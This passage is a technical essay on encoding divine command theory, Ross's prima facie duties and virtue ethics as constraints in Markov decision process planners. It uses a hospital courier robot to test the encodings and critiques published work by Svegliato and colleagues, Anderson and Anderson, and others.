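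Suppose God commands the robot to help the injured, and someone is lying injured in the yard. A developer could forbid the state in which the robot has left without helping, but the robot could satisfy that rule by standing beside the person forever. Forbidding any state in which three minutes have passed without help rules out waiting forever, but the developer has to add a clock to the model. If there is any chance that a jammed wheel will delay the robot past three minutes, the strict rule also excludes every policy that sends the robot into the yard.

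Forbidding actions works better here. In any state where the robot is next to an injured person, the developer can forbid everything except helping. But this doesn't require the robot to go to the yard. If it waits at S forever, it never meets the injured person, so it can obey every prohibition without helping anyone.

### A list without a commander

In divine command theory, an act is wrong because God forbids it, but the planner has no record of who chose the forbidden states or why. The same $F$ could come from a hospital manager, a fire regulation or a nonreligious philosopher, and the robot would behave the same way. Rautenbach and Keet describe the three roles that divine command theorists typically give to God as providing knowledge of morality, giving morality its meaning, and motivating people through eternal reward and punishment. $F$ contains at most some of the moral knowledge.

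The encoding also lacks Adams's protection against terrible commands. If a developer put "the patient has received the medicine" in $F$, the robot would reliably withhold medicine and the planner would label its policy moral. Adams can answer Cudworth by appealing to God's goodness, but the planner has no equivalent.

A defender of the encoding can reply that a planner needs only the content of the commands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes two kinds of divine command theory. A metaethical version explains what obligation is, which isn't enough to determine which corridor a robot should use. A normative version starts from a supreme obligation to obey God, and more specific duties follow from God's commands. On the normative version, a robot that follows a complete and correct list of commands does everything the theory requires of its conduct. Svegliato and colleagues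 also describe their frameworks as simplified examples that may miss some of the theory's nuances.

The reply is convincing where the list settles what to do. It is much weaker in the case of the yard, where the command's content is unclear. A believer who wondered whether a 10% chance of a slip counts as disobedience could ask what the command was for, and what a God who loves the patients would want. The planner has only the name of a state and a rule that treats all positive probabilities alike. Leaving out the commander therefore removes the explanation of why the command binds and also makes it harder to tell what the command requires.

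### Richer languages for commands

A logical language can represent more of a command than a set of states can. Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor developed a "divine-command computational logic" for robots. Their chapter appears in *Robot Ethics*, and a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes the logic as a natural-deduction system for the ethical control of a lethal robot. Natural deduction uses fixed rules to derive conclusions from premises one step at a time.

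In a system of this kind, a command can be a premise that requires or forbids either an act or a state. If the robot proves that it must not fire, the proof includes the command that the conclusion depends on, which restores some of what "just because" adds to the theory. Someone still has to supply the premises, so the robot is no better protected against false commands.

Logic has disadvantages for planning. A proof that several plans are permissible doesn't identify the fastest one, and ordinary deduction has no built-in way to handle a 10% chance that the agent slips. Svegliato and colleagues avoid logics because they consider them hard to use as autonomous systems become more complex.

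Makarova and Abbas keep the MDP and write the constraint in a logic that includes both time and probability. For the courier, we could require that "with probability at least 0.9, the robot stays out of W until it reaches G". Always taking the yard meets this threshold exactly. Taking the ward corridor fails. Waiting for ever also fails because the robot never reaches G. The formula therefore recovers two of the losses, since it can require the robot to achieve something and can limit the undiscounted risk over a whole run. But if the hospital raises the threshold to 0.95, no policy satisfies the formula.

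This makes the search harder. Makarova and Abbas consider only deterministic policies, and their algorithm starts from one that satisfies the formula. It then takes each state in turn, calculates how likely each action is to satisfy the formula from there, discards those below the threshold, and chooses the remaining action with the highest task value. According to their theorem, without random exploration this ends at a constrained local maximum, meaning that changing the action in any single state can't improve the policy without breaking the constraint. A policy that differs in two or more states may still be better.

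In one example, a robot in a six-state model had to reach a goal with probability at least 0.85 without first entering a hazard. The algorithm stopped at a local maximum after 13 steps, although a search through every policy had found a better one. Adding random exploration helped, but even the best setting found the global maximum in only 42 of 100 runs. The linear program for forbidden states always finds the global maximum.

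The algorithm as printed can also accept a policy that violates the constraint, because it compares each action with the threshold only from the state where the robot would take it. Suppose a robot must cross a yard with a 10% chance of disaster, then go down a ramp either slowly and safely or quickly with another 10% chance of disaster. If it goes slowly, its probability of avoiding disaster from the start is 0.9. Measured from the ramp, going quickly also has a probability of 0.9, which is above the threshold of 0.85, so the algorithm accepts it if it improves the task value. But the probability from the start is then only 0.81, below the threshold. Recalculating the probability from the start before accepting each change would fix this, but would take more computation.

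The formula doesn't represent God as the source of the duty either. Makarova and Abbas use a logic called Expected Act Utilitarianism, in which an agent ought to bring about whatever holds when it acts to maximise expected value. A divine command theorist would reject this explanation, because an action with the highest expected value isn't a duty unless God commands it. An engineer could use the formula without the utilitarian account of obligation, but the requirement would then have no stated source, just as with $F$.

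## Prima facie duties as a budget of penalties

An absolute prohibition kept the courier at S forever. The theory of prima facie duties is more flexible because any basic duty can give way to another when they conflict. Svegliato and colleagues encode the theory by attaching a penalty to each neglected duty and limiting the expected total penalty.

### Ross's theory

The philosopher W. D. Ross set out the theory in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross observes that people who keep a promise because they think they ought to are usually thinking about the promise, not about whether keeping it will have the best results. They would still miss a trivial appointment with a friend to help the victims of an accident. A utilitarian would say this is because helping does more good. Ross says that the duty to keep promises conflicts with the duty to relieve distress, which is more pressing here.

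The two explanations give different answers when the stakes are nearly equal. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else, and nothing else differs. A utilitarian has to break the promise. Ross thinks only a much larger difference would justify that.

An act is a prima facie duty when one of its features, such as keeping a promise, would make it our actual duty if no other morally significant feature counted against it. Many philosophers would now call such a feature a contributory reason. Our actual duty, which Ross calls duty proper, depends on the whole nature of the act. Ross compares this with gravity. A body tends to move towards each of the bodies that attract it, but its actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it.

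| Prima facie duty | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | a promise we made, openly or by implication |
| Reparation | a wrong we did |
| Gratitude | services that others did for us |
| Justice | happiness that people have or lack without deserving to |
| Beneficence | other people whose condition we can improve |
| Self-improvement | virtue or knowledge that we could gain |
| Non-maleficence | the harm we could do to others |

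Ross doesn't claim that the list is complete, and later treats justice and self-improvement as ways of producing good. That leaves the five basic duties listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010).

For Ross, the right act has the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, but he gives no formula for finding it. Avoiding harm is generally more binding than doing good, and promises, reparation and gratitude carry a lot of weight. Beyond that, he thinks no general rules are possible and quotes Aristotle: "The decision rests with perception." We judge an act as we judge a poem, by considering the whole, and we can't deduce the verdict from its separate merits and faults. John Rawls complained that a theory without rules for weighing its principles is only half a conception.

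An overridden duty doesn't disappear. According to Ross, someone who rightly breaks a promise should still feel compunction and has a duty to make it up to the other person.

### From penalties to a linear constraint

The ethical context has three parts: a set of duties $\Delta$, a penalty $\phi(\delta,s)$ for neglecting duty $\delta$ in state $s$, and a tolerance $\tau$. If $\Delta_{s'}$ is the set of duties that the agent neglects in state $s'$, the expected total penalty from state $s$ onwards is

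$$J^\pi(s)=\sum_{s'}T(s,\pi(s),s')\Big[\sum_{\delta\in\Delta_{s'}}\phi(\delta,s')+J^\pi(s')\Big]$$

A policy is moral if this total, averaged over the starting distribution, is no more than the tolerance:

$$\sum_s d(s)\,J^\pi(s)\le\tau$$

To express this in occupancies, we first work out the penalty that each action can be expected to bring on the next step. That is a fixed number, because it depends only on the transition probabilities and the penalties. Multiplying it by how often the agent takes the action, and adding up, gives the constraint:

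$$\sum_s\sum_a\mu(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\sum_{\delta\in\Delta_{s'}}\phi(\delta,s')\le\tau$$

It is linear, and one row covers every duty.

For the courier, suppose that the only duty is not to disturb the patients, with a penalty of 1 for entering W. The ward route always incurs the penalty and the yard route incurs it one time in ten, so the constraint is

$$\mu(S,ward)+0.1\,\mu(S,yard)\le\tau$$

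A robot that chooses ward with probability $p$ and yard otherwise has an expected penalty of $0.1+0.9p$. With a tolerance of 0.5, the largest permitted $p$ is 4/9, which gives a value of −3.9 + 2 × 4/9, or about −3.01.

| Tolerance | Best policy at S | Value | Penalty with discounting | Penalty without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always ward | −1.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | ward 4/9, yard 5/9 | −3.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
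| 0.1 | always yard | −3.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | wait 10/11, yard 1/11 | −6.95 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0 | always wait | −10 | 0 | 0 |

At zero tolerance, the constraint is the same as forbidding W. Above zero, the encoding can represent two of Ross's ideas that forbidden states can't, namely that a duty can be overridden and that neglecting an overridden duty still incurs a penalty.

### Spending the tolerance on the task

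At a tolerance of 0.5, the robot drives past the patients in four of nine runs, although the yard is open and no other duty requires it to hurry. For Ross, only a weightier duty can override a duty, but here the robot neglects its duty because the ward route scores better on the task. The planner can incur penalties up to the tolerance, and it incurs whichever ones most improve the task value.

If the cost of crossing the yard were 1.001 instead of 3, the ward route would be better by only 0.001, but the robot would still take it with probability 4/9. This is Ross's case of 1,001 units against 1,000, and the planner gives the answer that Ross rejects.

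The driving simulations of Svegliato and colleagues show the same effect. Their car has a duty of smooth operation, which it neglects by driving at low speed in light pedestrian traffic, and a duty of careful operation, which it neglects by driving at high speed, or at normal speed in heavy traffic. These duties never conflict, because normal speed in light traffic and low speed in heavy traffic satisfy both.

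Driving that way reduces value by 21.13% from the unconstrained level on the first navigation task, as the simulations with forbidden states showed. With tolerances of 3, 6 and 9, the loss falls to 16.07%, 11.96% and 7.91%. All of that improvement comes from neglecting duties to save time. In Svegliato and colleagues' example route, the car uses its tolerance on the first road, where it sometimes goes faster than the traffic warrants. Like the user study, the simulations therefore test whether the planner stays within a limit, and they leave out the conflicts that Ross's theory is about.

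Saving time may also be morally important, because a faster courier helps more patients. If so, that benefit belongs on the list of duties, where the hospital can decide how much it weighs against disturbing people. The task reward also includes factors that have nothing to do with patients, such as wear on the wheels.

Putting the benefit on the list reveals a further problem. Suppose the hospital adds a duty to deliver medicine promptly. For an ordinary parcel, each step spent waiting at S has a penalty of 0.05. For an urgent one, each step waiting has a penalty of 2, and so does entering the slower yard. The total discounted penalties are:

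| Parcel | Always ward | Always yard | Wait forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Urgent | 1 | 1.9 | 20 |

If these numbers reflect the importance of the duties, the robot should go through the yard with an ordinary parcel and through the ward with an urgent one. But with a tolerance of 0.5, the robot still takes an ordinary parcel through the ward with probability 4/9. When the parcel is urgent, every policy exceeds the limit and the planner is unrealizable. Raising the tolerance to 1 makes the urgent delivery possible, but then the robot takes every ordinary parcel through the ward as well.

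The hospital could instead solve two programs for each kind of parcel, first to find the lowest possible total penalty, then to find the best task value at that penalty. The robot would then take the right route in both cases, and the task reward would only break ties, as in Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner. This is closer to Ross, who compares the available acts with one another rather than with a fixed limit. But it depends on a complete list of duties, because without the duty to deliver, the lowest possible penalty is zero and the robot would wait at S forever.

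A single tolerance also lets the planner violate one duty more if it violates another less. Separate limits for each duty would prevent that and keep the program linear. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a learning agent that handles obligations individually. To respect a moral constraint, the agent can follow any sequence of actions as long as the probability of a violation stays below a threshold throughout. To pursue a moral goal, it must take the one action that a policy for that goal selects. The thresholds still allow some risk of violation, but complying more closely with one constraint doesn't let the agent violate another more.

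### Penalties that shrink with time

The formula for $J^\pi$ has no discount factor, so neglecting a duty counts the same whenever it happens, but the constraint uses discounted occupancies. Svegliato and colleagues had already combined the same undiscounted principle with discounted occupancies in 2020. The two tests agree for the courier at tolerances of 0.1 and above, because the robot leaves S immediately and there is no delay to discount.

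At a tolerance of 0.05, the program and the printed principle give different results. The program returns an occupancy of 0.5 for crossing the yard and 5 for waiting, the same delaying policy that a limit on discounted visits to W produced. Its discounted penalty is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, exactly equal to the tolerance. But the robot still enters W with probability 0.1, so under the printed principle the penalty is 0.1, twice the tolerance, and the policy is immoral.

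The coin-tossing robot, which crosses immediately in half the runs and waits forever in the rest, has the same occupancies. But its penalty is 0.05 with or without discounting, so it passes both tests.

The gap can be much larger in long tasks. Suppose a robot neglects no duty on its first 22 moves, then neglects one on every later move forever, with a penalty of 1 each time. Its undiscounted total is infinite, but its discounted total is 10 × 0.9²², or about 0.98, which meets a tolerance of 1.

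Dropping the discount from the constraint wouldn't work for every robot. If a patrol robot never finishes its task and occasionally neglects a duty, its undiscounted penalty is infinite, however rare the lapses are. And if the task is discounted but the penalties are not, one set of occupancies can no longer measure both.

Developers could add the discount to the principle instead, which would make the two tests agree in states that the robot visits. But the principle would then imply that neglecting a duty matters less if it happens later, which isn't part of Ross's theory.

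For a task with a time limit, the developer can do better by adding a clock to the state and dividing each penalty by the discount that will apply at that time. A penalty of 1 that falls ten steps from now becomes about 2.87, and discounting brings it back to 1. With a tolerance of 0.05, the courier then crosses immediately with probability one half and otherwise never crosses. This policy satisfies the principle as printed, but half the parcels never arrive.

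Using an expected penalty departs from Ross even without discounting. Ross argues that if I have promised to return a book to a friend, I haven't done my duty until my friend has it, however carefully I posted it. By that standard, whether the courier robot fulfills its duty to the patients depends on whether it slips while crossing the yard, but the planner assigns a penalty of 0.1 either way. The constraint therefore measures the risk of neglecting a duty rather than actual neglect. This is hard to avoid, because a planner has to choose an action before the outcome occurs.

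### Duties that come from the past

Penalties depend on the current state, while the duties of fidelity, reparation and gratitude depend on what happened earlier. The state W records that the robot is in the corridor but not whether it promised a patient to stay out until noon, so the penalty is the same either way.

Adding the history to the state, as with the one-step warning, fixes this. The developer splits each state into two versions, one in which the promise stands and one in which it doesn't, and gives W a higher penalty in the first. A third version could record that the patient has released the robot from its promise. But with a separate yes-or-no record for each of 20 patients, every original state becomes 2²⁰ states, more than a million.

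Reparation needs similar records, but even with them the planner may not treat it as Ross would. Suppose that after passing through the corridor the robot can stop at the nurses' desk so that someone can settle the patients, which takes one extra step at a cost of 1. If the robot doesn't stop, it neglects its duty of reparation at each later step, with a penalty of 0.05 each time. With discounting, the penalties from its arrival at G onwards add 0.45 per corridor visit.

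With the tolerance still at 0.5, the best policy never stops at the desk to make amends. The robot stays within the limit by disturbing fewer patients: it cuts its probability of taking the ward route from 4/9 to about 0.27, for a value of −3.36. If it always made amends, it could keep the probability at 4/9, but the value would fall to −3.42.

Ross would object that the robot owes amends to the patient it disturbed. Sparing other patients on other days doesn't repay that debt. Adding up penalties loses what Ross calls "the highly personal character of duty". (The printed principle, without discounting, would require amends every time, because a debt that is never repaid adds up to an infinite penalty.)

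Another approach is to make promises a separate part of the planner. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares five agents in a simulated search and rescue task. A user assigns a rescue vehicle to save John by a deadline, and the vehicle can pick up other victims on the way. One agent combines a score for rescues with a rule against entering hazardous areas. In the paper's example, it makes a detour to save Sheila, avoids the hazards, and reaches John too late. A "dutiful" agent makes the same calculations, but also checks whether a detour would leave enough time to save John. It refuses the detour to Sheila, rescues John, and then goes back for a third victim, Max.

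The other agent may fail partly because it is short-sighted. It compares its present score with its score just after picking Sheila up, when John may still be alive. A planner that looked further ahead would count John's death even if it gave promises no special weight. The separate check matters in the case Ross asks about, where the totals are nearly equal.

But the check goes too far in the other direction. The dutiful agent refuses any detour that endangers the assigned rescue, even one that would save ten people. This is closer to the view Ross attributes to Kant, that a promise may never be broken to relieve distress. Ross's own view lies between the two agents, since he gives a promise a lot of weight but allows a great enough good to override it.

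A larger state space therefore lets the planner represent obligations from the past and penalize a second disturbance of the same patient more than the first. It doesn't stop the planner from accepting penalties up to its tolerance to do better on the task, or determine how much each duty should weigh.

### Learning how to weigh duties

Every number in the penalty function has to be set before the robot starts work, whereas Ross leaves the weighing of duties to judgment in each case. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have tried to extract that judgment from examples. With Chris Armen, they argued in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006) that without a decision procedure, people can justify whatever they want to do by claiming that the duty that favors it is the strongest.

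Anderson and colleagues' program MedEthEx is designed for cases in which a patient has refused treatment and a healthcare worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores each option from −2 to 2 on how far it violates or satisfies three duties: avoiding harm, doing good, and respecting the patient's autonomy. The ethicist also judges which option is right. The program then uses inductive logic programming to search for a general rule that agrees with these judgments. Anderson and colleagues report that four of the 18 possible cases were enough to learn a rule that covered the rest.

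The rule, as Hooker and Kim report in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, is to challenge a decision if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or mean a severe loss of benefit. No fixed weights on the three duties can reproduce this. Trying again scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting scores 1 if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and 2 if it is, so trying again costs 2 or 3 points of autonomy. Let $w$ be the weight of a point of autonomy and $h$ the weighted importance of preventing minor harm, with severe harm counting double. When only harm and autonomy are at stake, the rule requires

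- $h>2w$, because minor harm justifies challenging a decision that isn't fully autonomous
- $2h<3w$, because even severe harm doesn't justify challenging a fully autonomous one

The first line implies that $2h$ is greater than $4w$, which contradicts the second.

This doesn't rule out a budget of penalties that adds up the duties neglected in each state, because $\phi$ can take a different value in each state. A developer could make the penalty for pressing a patient much larger in states where the patient's decision is fully autonomous. But the developer still has to decide how each kind of case should be resolved before setting the penalties, and the case-based method at least makes those decisions explicit.

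*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to other areas, including a car that can take control from its driver. If the driver keeps drifting out of an otherwise clear lane, taking control scores two points better for staying in the lane and two points worse for respecting the driver's autonomy. The ethicist says the car should take control. The program starts with a rule that treats every action as at least as good as any other. It then raises the minimum scores the rule requires until the rule excludes every option the ethicist rejected. If this also excludes an option the ethicist preferred, the program adds an alternative set of minimum scores to cover it.

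The rule learned from six driving cases has a serious gap. It ranks one action above another if the first does at least one point better at either staying in the lane or preventing imminent harm, whatever the other scores. If the car must either stay in its lane and hit a pedestrian or swerve out of it, the rule ranks each action above the other. None of the six cases included that choice. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a few cases can't cover everything and expect more cases to improve the rule, but a developer would have to think of the missing cases before the car encountered them.

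To evaluate the learned rules, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 questions from four areas. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. The project's own ethicist was one of the five and agreed every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions came from the cases used for training, so the result mostly shows that other ethicists share the verdicts the system learned from, and is weaker evidence that the rules work in new cases.

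The method also compares only two actions at a time. Anderson and Anderson leave time and probability to the parts of the system that supply the scores. A penalty budget handles both directly, since the planner can plan a whole route and account for a one-in-ten chance of incurring a penalty.

Hooker and Kim reject the reliance on intuition altogether. They point out that irrelevant features of a situation can affect people's moral intuitions, and argue that professional ethicists do no better. They admit that their evidence about ethicists is indirect, because it concerns whether ethicists live up to their beliefs. They also object that the system can't help where ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson think machines shouldn't make decisions in such cases, but a machine that does nothing has still made a choice. Ross would defend relying on intuition, since on his view any moral theory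 has to fit the convictions of thoughtful people.

Hooker and Kim also object that this scoring makes a person's autonomy depend on how many people stand to gain from violating it, and they see no reason why it should. Suppose a company could benefit its shareholders by testifying falsely against an innocent manager. With one shareholder, a score of −2 for violating the manager's autonomy outweighs a benefit of 1. With 10,000 shareholders, the score would have to be −10,001 to outweigh their combined benefit.

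This is a good argument against adding up scores, and so against a planner that minimises total penalties. It is less effective against the learned rules, which set minimum scores. Under the medical rule, for example, no amount of benefit justifies challenging a fully autonomous decision.

Logic offers another way to represent conflicting duties. *Judging Actions on the Basis of Prima Facie Duties* (2019) combines Ross's theory with a multi-valued deontic logic to control or assess a self-driving car. Such a logic has values besides true and false, which helps when one norm requires an act and another forbids it. Hooker and Kim replace Ross's duties with conditions on an agent's reasons, written in quantified modal logic, a formal language for what must or could be the case. They treat every action as part of a plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". The agent must be able to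 believe rationally that the reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted the same way. The plan must also not interfere with other people's ethical plans.

They apply this to a system that reminds a patient to take medicine that would make them slightly more comfortable. When the patient refuses, the system could notify a supervisor. Anderson and Anderson's ethicists say it shouldn't, out of respect for the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim reply that notifying the supervisor doesn't stop the patient from doing anything, so it doesn't violate autonomy. If the patient would lose privileges as a result, the system needs the patient's informed consent to the policy.

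The logic gives a clear answer here only after Hooker and Kim have decided that a violation of autonomy must interfere with someone's actions. A patient who wanted the refusal kept private might reasonably disagree. Hooker and Kim do not analyse the concept of interference, which they assume is clear enough in practice, so a programmer would still need judgment to decide what counts as interference.

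## Virtue ethics as imitation of recorded exemplars

Virtue ethicists have long argued that nobody can apply moral rules well without judgment, so they start from people who have that judgment and ask how they would act. Svegliato and colleagues encode this approach as recordings of good behavior. The planner may choose an action in a state only if somebody in the recordings took it in that state.

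### Character and practical wisdom

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a virtue as a deep-seated disposition to notice, feel and act in certain ways for certain reasons. An honest shopkeeper gives the right change because anything else would be dishonest. A shopkeeper who does the same only for fear of getting caught lacks the virtue. The entry therefore calls it reckless to credit someone with a virtue after seeing one action, or even several similar ones, without knowing their reasons.

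Virtue also requires practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*. This is the understanding that lets someone with good intentions do the right thing. A kind child may hide a painful truth from someone who needs to hear it, a mistake a wise adult would avoid. Practical wisdom comes with experience and includes the ability to see which features of a situation matter morally.

The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse used these ideas to define an action as right if and only if a virtuous agent, acting in character, would do it in the circumstances. McAleer (2010) points out in *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics* that this definition still needs an account of what the virtues are.

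Linda Zagzebski's version of the theory, exemplarism, begins with people instead of a list of virtues. We learn what virtue is by studying the people around us whom we admire and want to be like. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, compare this with learning the word "water". A child can use the word correctly by knowing which stuff it refers to, without knowing a definition or any chemistry.

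Exemplarism is convenient for engineers because they can record an admirable person without first defining admirable conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, exemplarists expect us to compare many exemplars, work out which of their similarities matter, and gradually form general ideas of virtue and vice. They don't think we should stop before every action and ask what our exemplars would do. The encoding uses the recordings but leaves out the later work of comparing exemplars and forming general ideas from them.

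### From recordings to a constraint

The ethical context is a set $M$ of trajectories. Each one lists the states that a moral exemplar passed through and the action taken in each, ending with a final state. The alignment function $\alpha(s,a)$ is true if at least one trajectory contains action $a$ in state $s$. A policy is moral if its action is aligned in every state:

$$\rho_M(\pi)=\bigwedge_{s\in S}\alpha(s,\pi(s))$$

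The corresponding constraint, as Svegliato and colleagues print it, is

$$\mu(s,a)\le[\alpha(s,a)]\quad\text{for every } s,a$$

The square brackets turn "true" into 1 and "false" into 0. An action that no exemplar took therefore has an occupancy of zero, which bans it.

Suppose the hospital records a considerate porter, Ana, who takes the yard at S, goes on from Y and arrives at G. The approved actions are therefore yard at S and go at Y. But the robot slips into the ward corridor, W, one time in ten. Ana never went there, so the robot has no approved action at W. It has none at G either, because the recording ends when Ana arrives. The problem therefore has no solution, even though the robot's only possible action at W is to leave, which nobody would object to.

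Adding a recording of another porter, Ben, fixes this. Ben starts at W, goes to G and stays there for a step. Every state now has exactly one approved action, and the policy of always taking the yard satisfies the principle. This policy has a value of −3.9, so the price of morality is 2.

The printed constraint still rejects this policy:

| State and action | Who took it | Printed limit | Occupancy under always yard |
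|---|---|---|---|
| S, yard | Ana | 1 | 1 |
| S, ward | nobody | 0 | 0 |
| S, wait | nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Y, go | Ana | 1 | 0.81 |
| W, go | Ben | 1 | 0.09 |
| G, stay | Ben | 1 | 8.1 |

Staying at G has an occupancy of 8.1, over its limit of 1. No policy could satisfy the limits even if exemplars had demonstrated every action. The courier's occupancies always add up to 10, but limits of 1 on the model's six state-action pairs allow a total of at most 6.

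A limit of 1 would be correct on the scale in Cevher's slides, where the occupancies add up to 1. The program that Svegliato and colleagues use isn't scaled that way, so the limit should be $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here and which no occupancy can exceed. With that limit, the constraint bans unapproved actions and leaves approved ones unrestricted, as the principle requires in the states the robot visits. The solver then returns the yard policy.

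### Courses that no exemplar followed

The alignment function checks each state-action pair separately, so the planner can combine parts of different recordings into a course of action that no exemplar followed.

Suppose the hospital also records Cara, who considerately waits one step at S so that staff can clear the way, then walks through the ward corridor to G. Her recording adds both waiting and taking the ward corridor at S to the approved actions. With Ana's and Ben's recordings included, all six actions in the model are now approved, so the constraint no longer rules anything out. The robot drives into the corridor without waiting, with a value of −1.9 and a price of morality of zero. The porters who set out from S either avoided the patients or gave the staff some warning, and the robot does neither. It could also wait at S forever and still count as virtuous.

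Splitting S into "just arrived" and "has waited" solves this. Cara's recording then permits waiting in the first state and the ward in the second, so the best permitted policy is to wait one step and then take the corridor, as Cara did, for a value of −2.71. The drawback is that each recording now covers a smaller share of the states, so the hospital needs more recordings.

Combining recordings can help the robot. When it follows Ana into the yard, slips, and then leaves the corridor as Ben did, it takes a course that neither of them took. A rule that allowed only complete recorded journeys would have left it stuck at W. But the planner can't distinguish a harmless combination from one that omits the part that made the behavior considerate.

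The alignment function also ignores how often exemplars do something. Ana might take the yard on 99 mornings and the ward on one, when a patient urgently needs medicine. If the model doesn't include urgency, the recordings approve both routes at S and the robot takes the ward every time. The hospital could require the robot to match Ana's frequencies, and this constraint would be linear:

$$\mu(S,ward)\le 0.01\,\big[\mu(S,ward)+\mu(S,yard)+\mu(S,wait)\big]$$

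But the robot would then use the ward on a random 1% of its visits to S instead of in emergencies.

Because one recording is enough to approve an action, a larger set of exemplars can only permit more policies. A hospital that recorded 50 porters would have a weaker constraint than one that recorded only its most careful porter. In the driving simulations, however, larger sets permitted fewer policies, which the definition can't explain.

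### Situations that nobody recorded

Svegliato and colleagues describe virtue ethics as doing what a virtuous person does "in a similar situation", but their formula requires the same state. In their driving model, a road state includes the particular road as well as the traffic and the car's speed. A recording of someone driving slowly past a crowd on one street therefore doesn't make it acceptable to drive slowly past a crowd on the next street.

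The developers avoid this problem by defining the car's cautious trajectories for every road, with normal speed in light pedestrian traffic and low speed in heavy traffic, so the planner always has an approved action. But they have then generated the examples from a rule they wrote, which doesn't require a virtuous driver to exist.

Real recordings would not cover every state. If porters slipped in the yard as often as the robot does, ten recorded crossings might still not include W. If they never slipped, even years of recordings would not show what they would do in the corridor.

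Practical wisdom matters most in situations like these. If a visitor collapsed in the yard, Ana would know to stop and call for help, even if she had never seen it happen. Hursthouse's definition covers this case because it is based on what a virtuous agent *would* do, while the encoding permits only what an exemplar has already done. If the model gives every yard crossing some chance of a collapse, that one unrecorded state leaves the robot with no permitted policy, even for ordinary mornings. This failure at least appears before the robot sets off, while the developers can still make more recordings. A planner that guessed might get the emergency wrong without warning.

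Recordings also omit reasons. Ana might take the yard out of concern for the patients, or to smoke a cigarette on the way. The two recordings would be identical, but they would support different conclusions about a day when the ward is empty. If Ana cares about the patients, the corridor is now fine, while a smoker would still go outside. To extend Ana's behavior to a new situation, the hospital has to know why Ana acted, and for that someone has to talk to Ana. (Whether the robot needs good motives of its own is a separate dispute.)

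### Johnson's objection

Some situations are missing from the record because virtuous people never get into them. Johnson (2003), in *Virtue and right*, raised this as a problem for Hursthouse's definition itself. In Johnson's example, which McAleer discusses, a habitual liar who wants to become honest might do well to list the lies they still tell. A fully honest person wouldn't keep such a list, so the definition can't count keeping one as right. McAleer adds a less serious case, in which a temperate person can safely walk down the ice cream aisle but someone who can't resist ice cream should stay away.

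A robot that slips into W differs from a habitual liar because a considerate person could also end up in the corridor by accident and would know to leave. The hospital can therefore place Ben there and record what happens. It can't place a fully honest person in a habitual liar's position, because the bad habit is part of that position.

The liar's problem arises when a planner's state includes the agent's own faults. If the courier robot's steering drifts and its state records that it has hit two beds this week, it should probably stop making deliveries and report itself for repair. A porter with good control of a trolley never builds up such a record, so the hospital has no exemplar for the robot to copy in that state.

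In *How to Think About Virtue and Right*, Valerie Tiberius defines right action by the virtuous agent's reasons instead of the agent's actions. Honest people tell the truth partly out of respect for others, and a liar can keep a list for the same reason. McAleer objects that reasons this broad can justify almost anything. In the television series *Dexter*, a serial killer targets unpunished criminals, and his stepsister is a police detective. Both want justice and a safer city. Narrower reasons would distinguish the killer from the detective, but might also distinguish the liar from the honest person. The planner can't use Tiberius's definition in any case, because $M$ contains no reasons.

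In one of four replies, McAleer defines an action as wrong if and only if a fully vicious agent, acting in character, would do it. Such an agent makes no effort to improve, so it is wrong for the liar to make no effort.

This reply is easy to encode. The hospital could record inconsiderate porters and ban whatever they did. An unrecorded state would then permit every action instead of none, so the robot with faulty steering could report itself. But an inconsiderate porter who walks through the ward also leaves it by going to G. Banning that action would leave the robot with no permitted action at W, and the yard would become impossible again because of the slips. McAleer's definition avoids this with the words "acting in character", since leaving a corridor isn't a sign of vice. But a recording doesn't show which actions express the person's character. Good exemplars raise the same problem,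 because not everything Ana does comes from virtue.

Another of McAleer's replies keeps Hursthouse's definition and accepts that some actions are wrong but good to do. McAleer suggests that a smoker who cuts down from two packs a day to half a pack still does something wrong with each cigarette but is making praiseworthy progress. A moral principle that only passes or fails policies can't represent this.

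The remaining two replies change the standard of rightness. One, based on the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, includes a virtue of righteousness that can require people to improve themselves. The other, based on Christine Swanton's work, counts an action as right if it respects, expresses or promotes virtue. Keeping the list promotes honesty, so it is right by this standard even if no honest person would do it. To use Swanton's standard, a planner would need to predict how actions change the agent's character, and ordinary task models don't include those changes.

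Russell (2008), in *That “Ought” Does Not Imply “Right”*, denies that Johnson's example contradicts the definition, arguing that virtue ethicists distinguish what someone ought to do from what is right. The liar can therefore be obliged to keep the list without that being a right action. This is probably the most useful reply for an engineer, because it suggests that when the exemplars don't cover a state, the developers need another standard to decide what the robot ought to do. A maintenance rule would be enough for the courier with faulty steering, but it would come from outside the encoding of virtue ethics.

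### Learning traits instead of single actions

A planner that learned general traits from its exemplars could act in more situations. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed work on machines that learn from rewards. They classified only four papers as virtue ethics of any kind, compared with 12 as deontology, the family of theories based on duties and rules. They attribute the shortage to the difficulty of turning virtue ethics into code.

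Govindarajulu and colleagues give a logical account of learning from exemplars, based on Zagzebski's theory. It has three steps:

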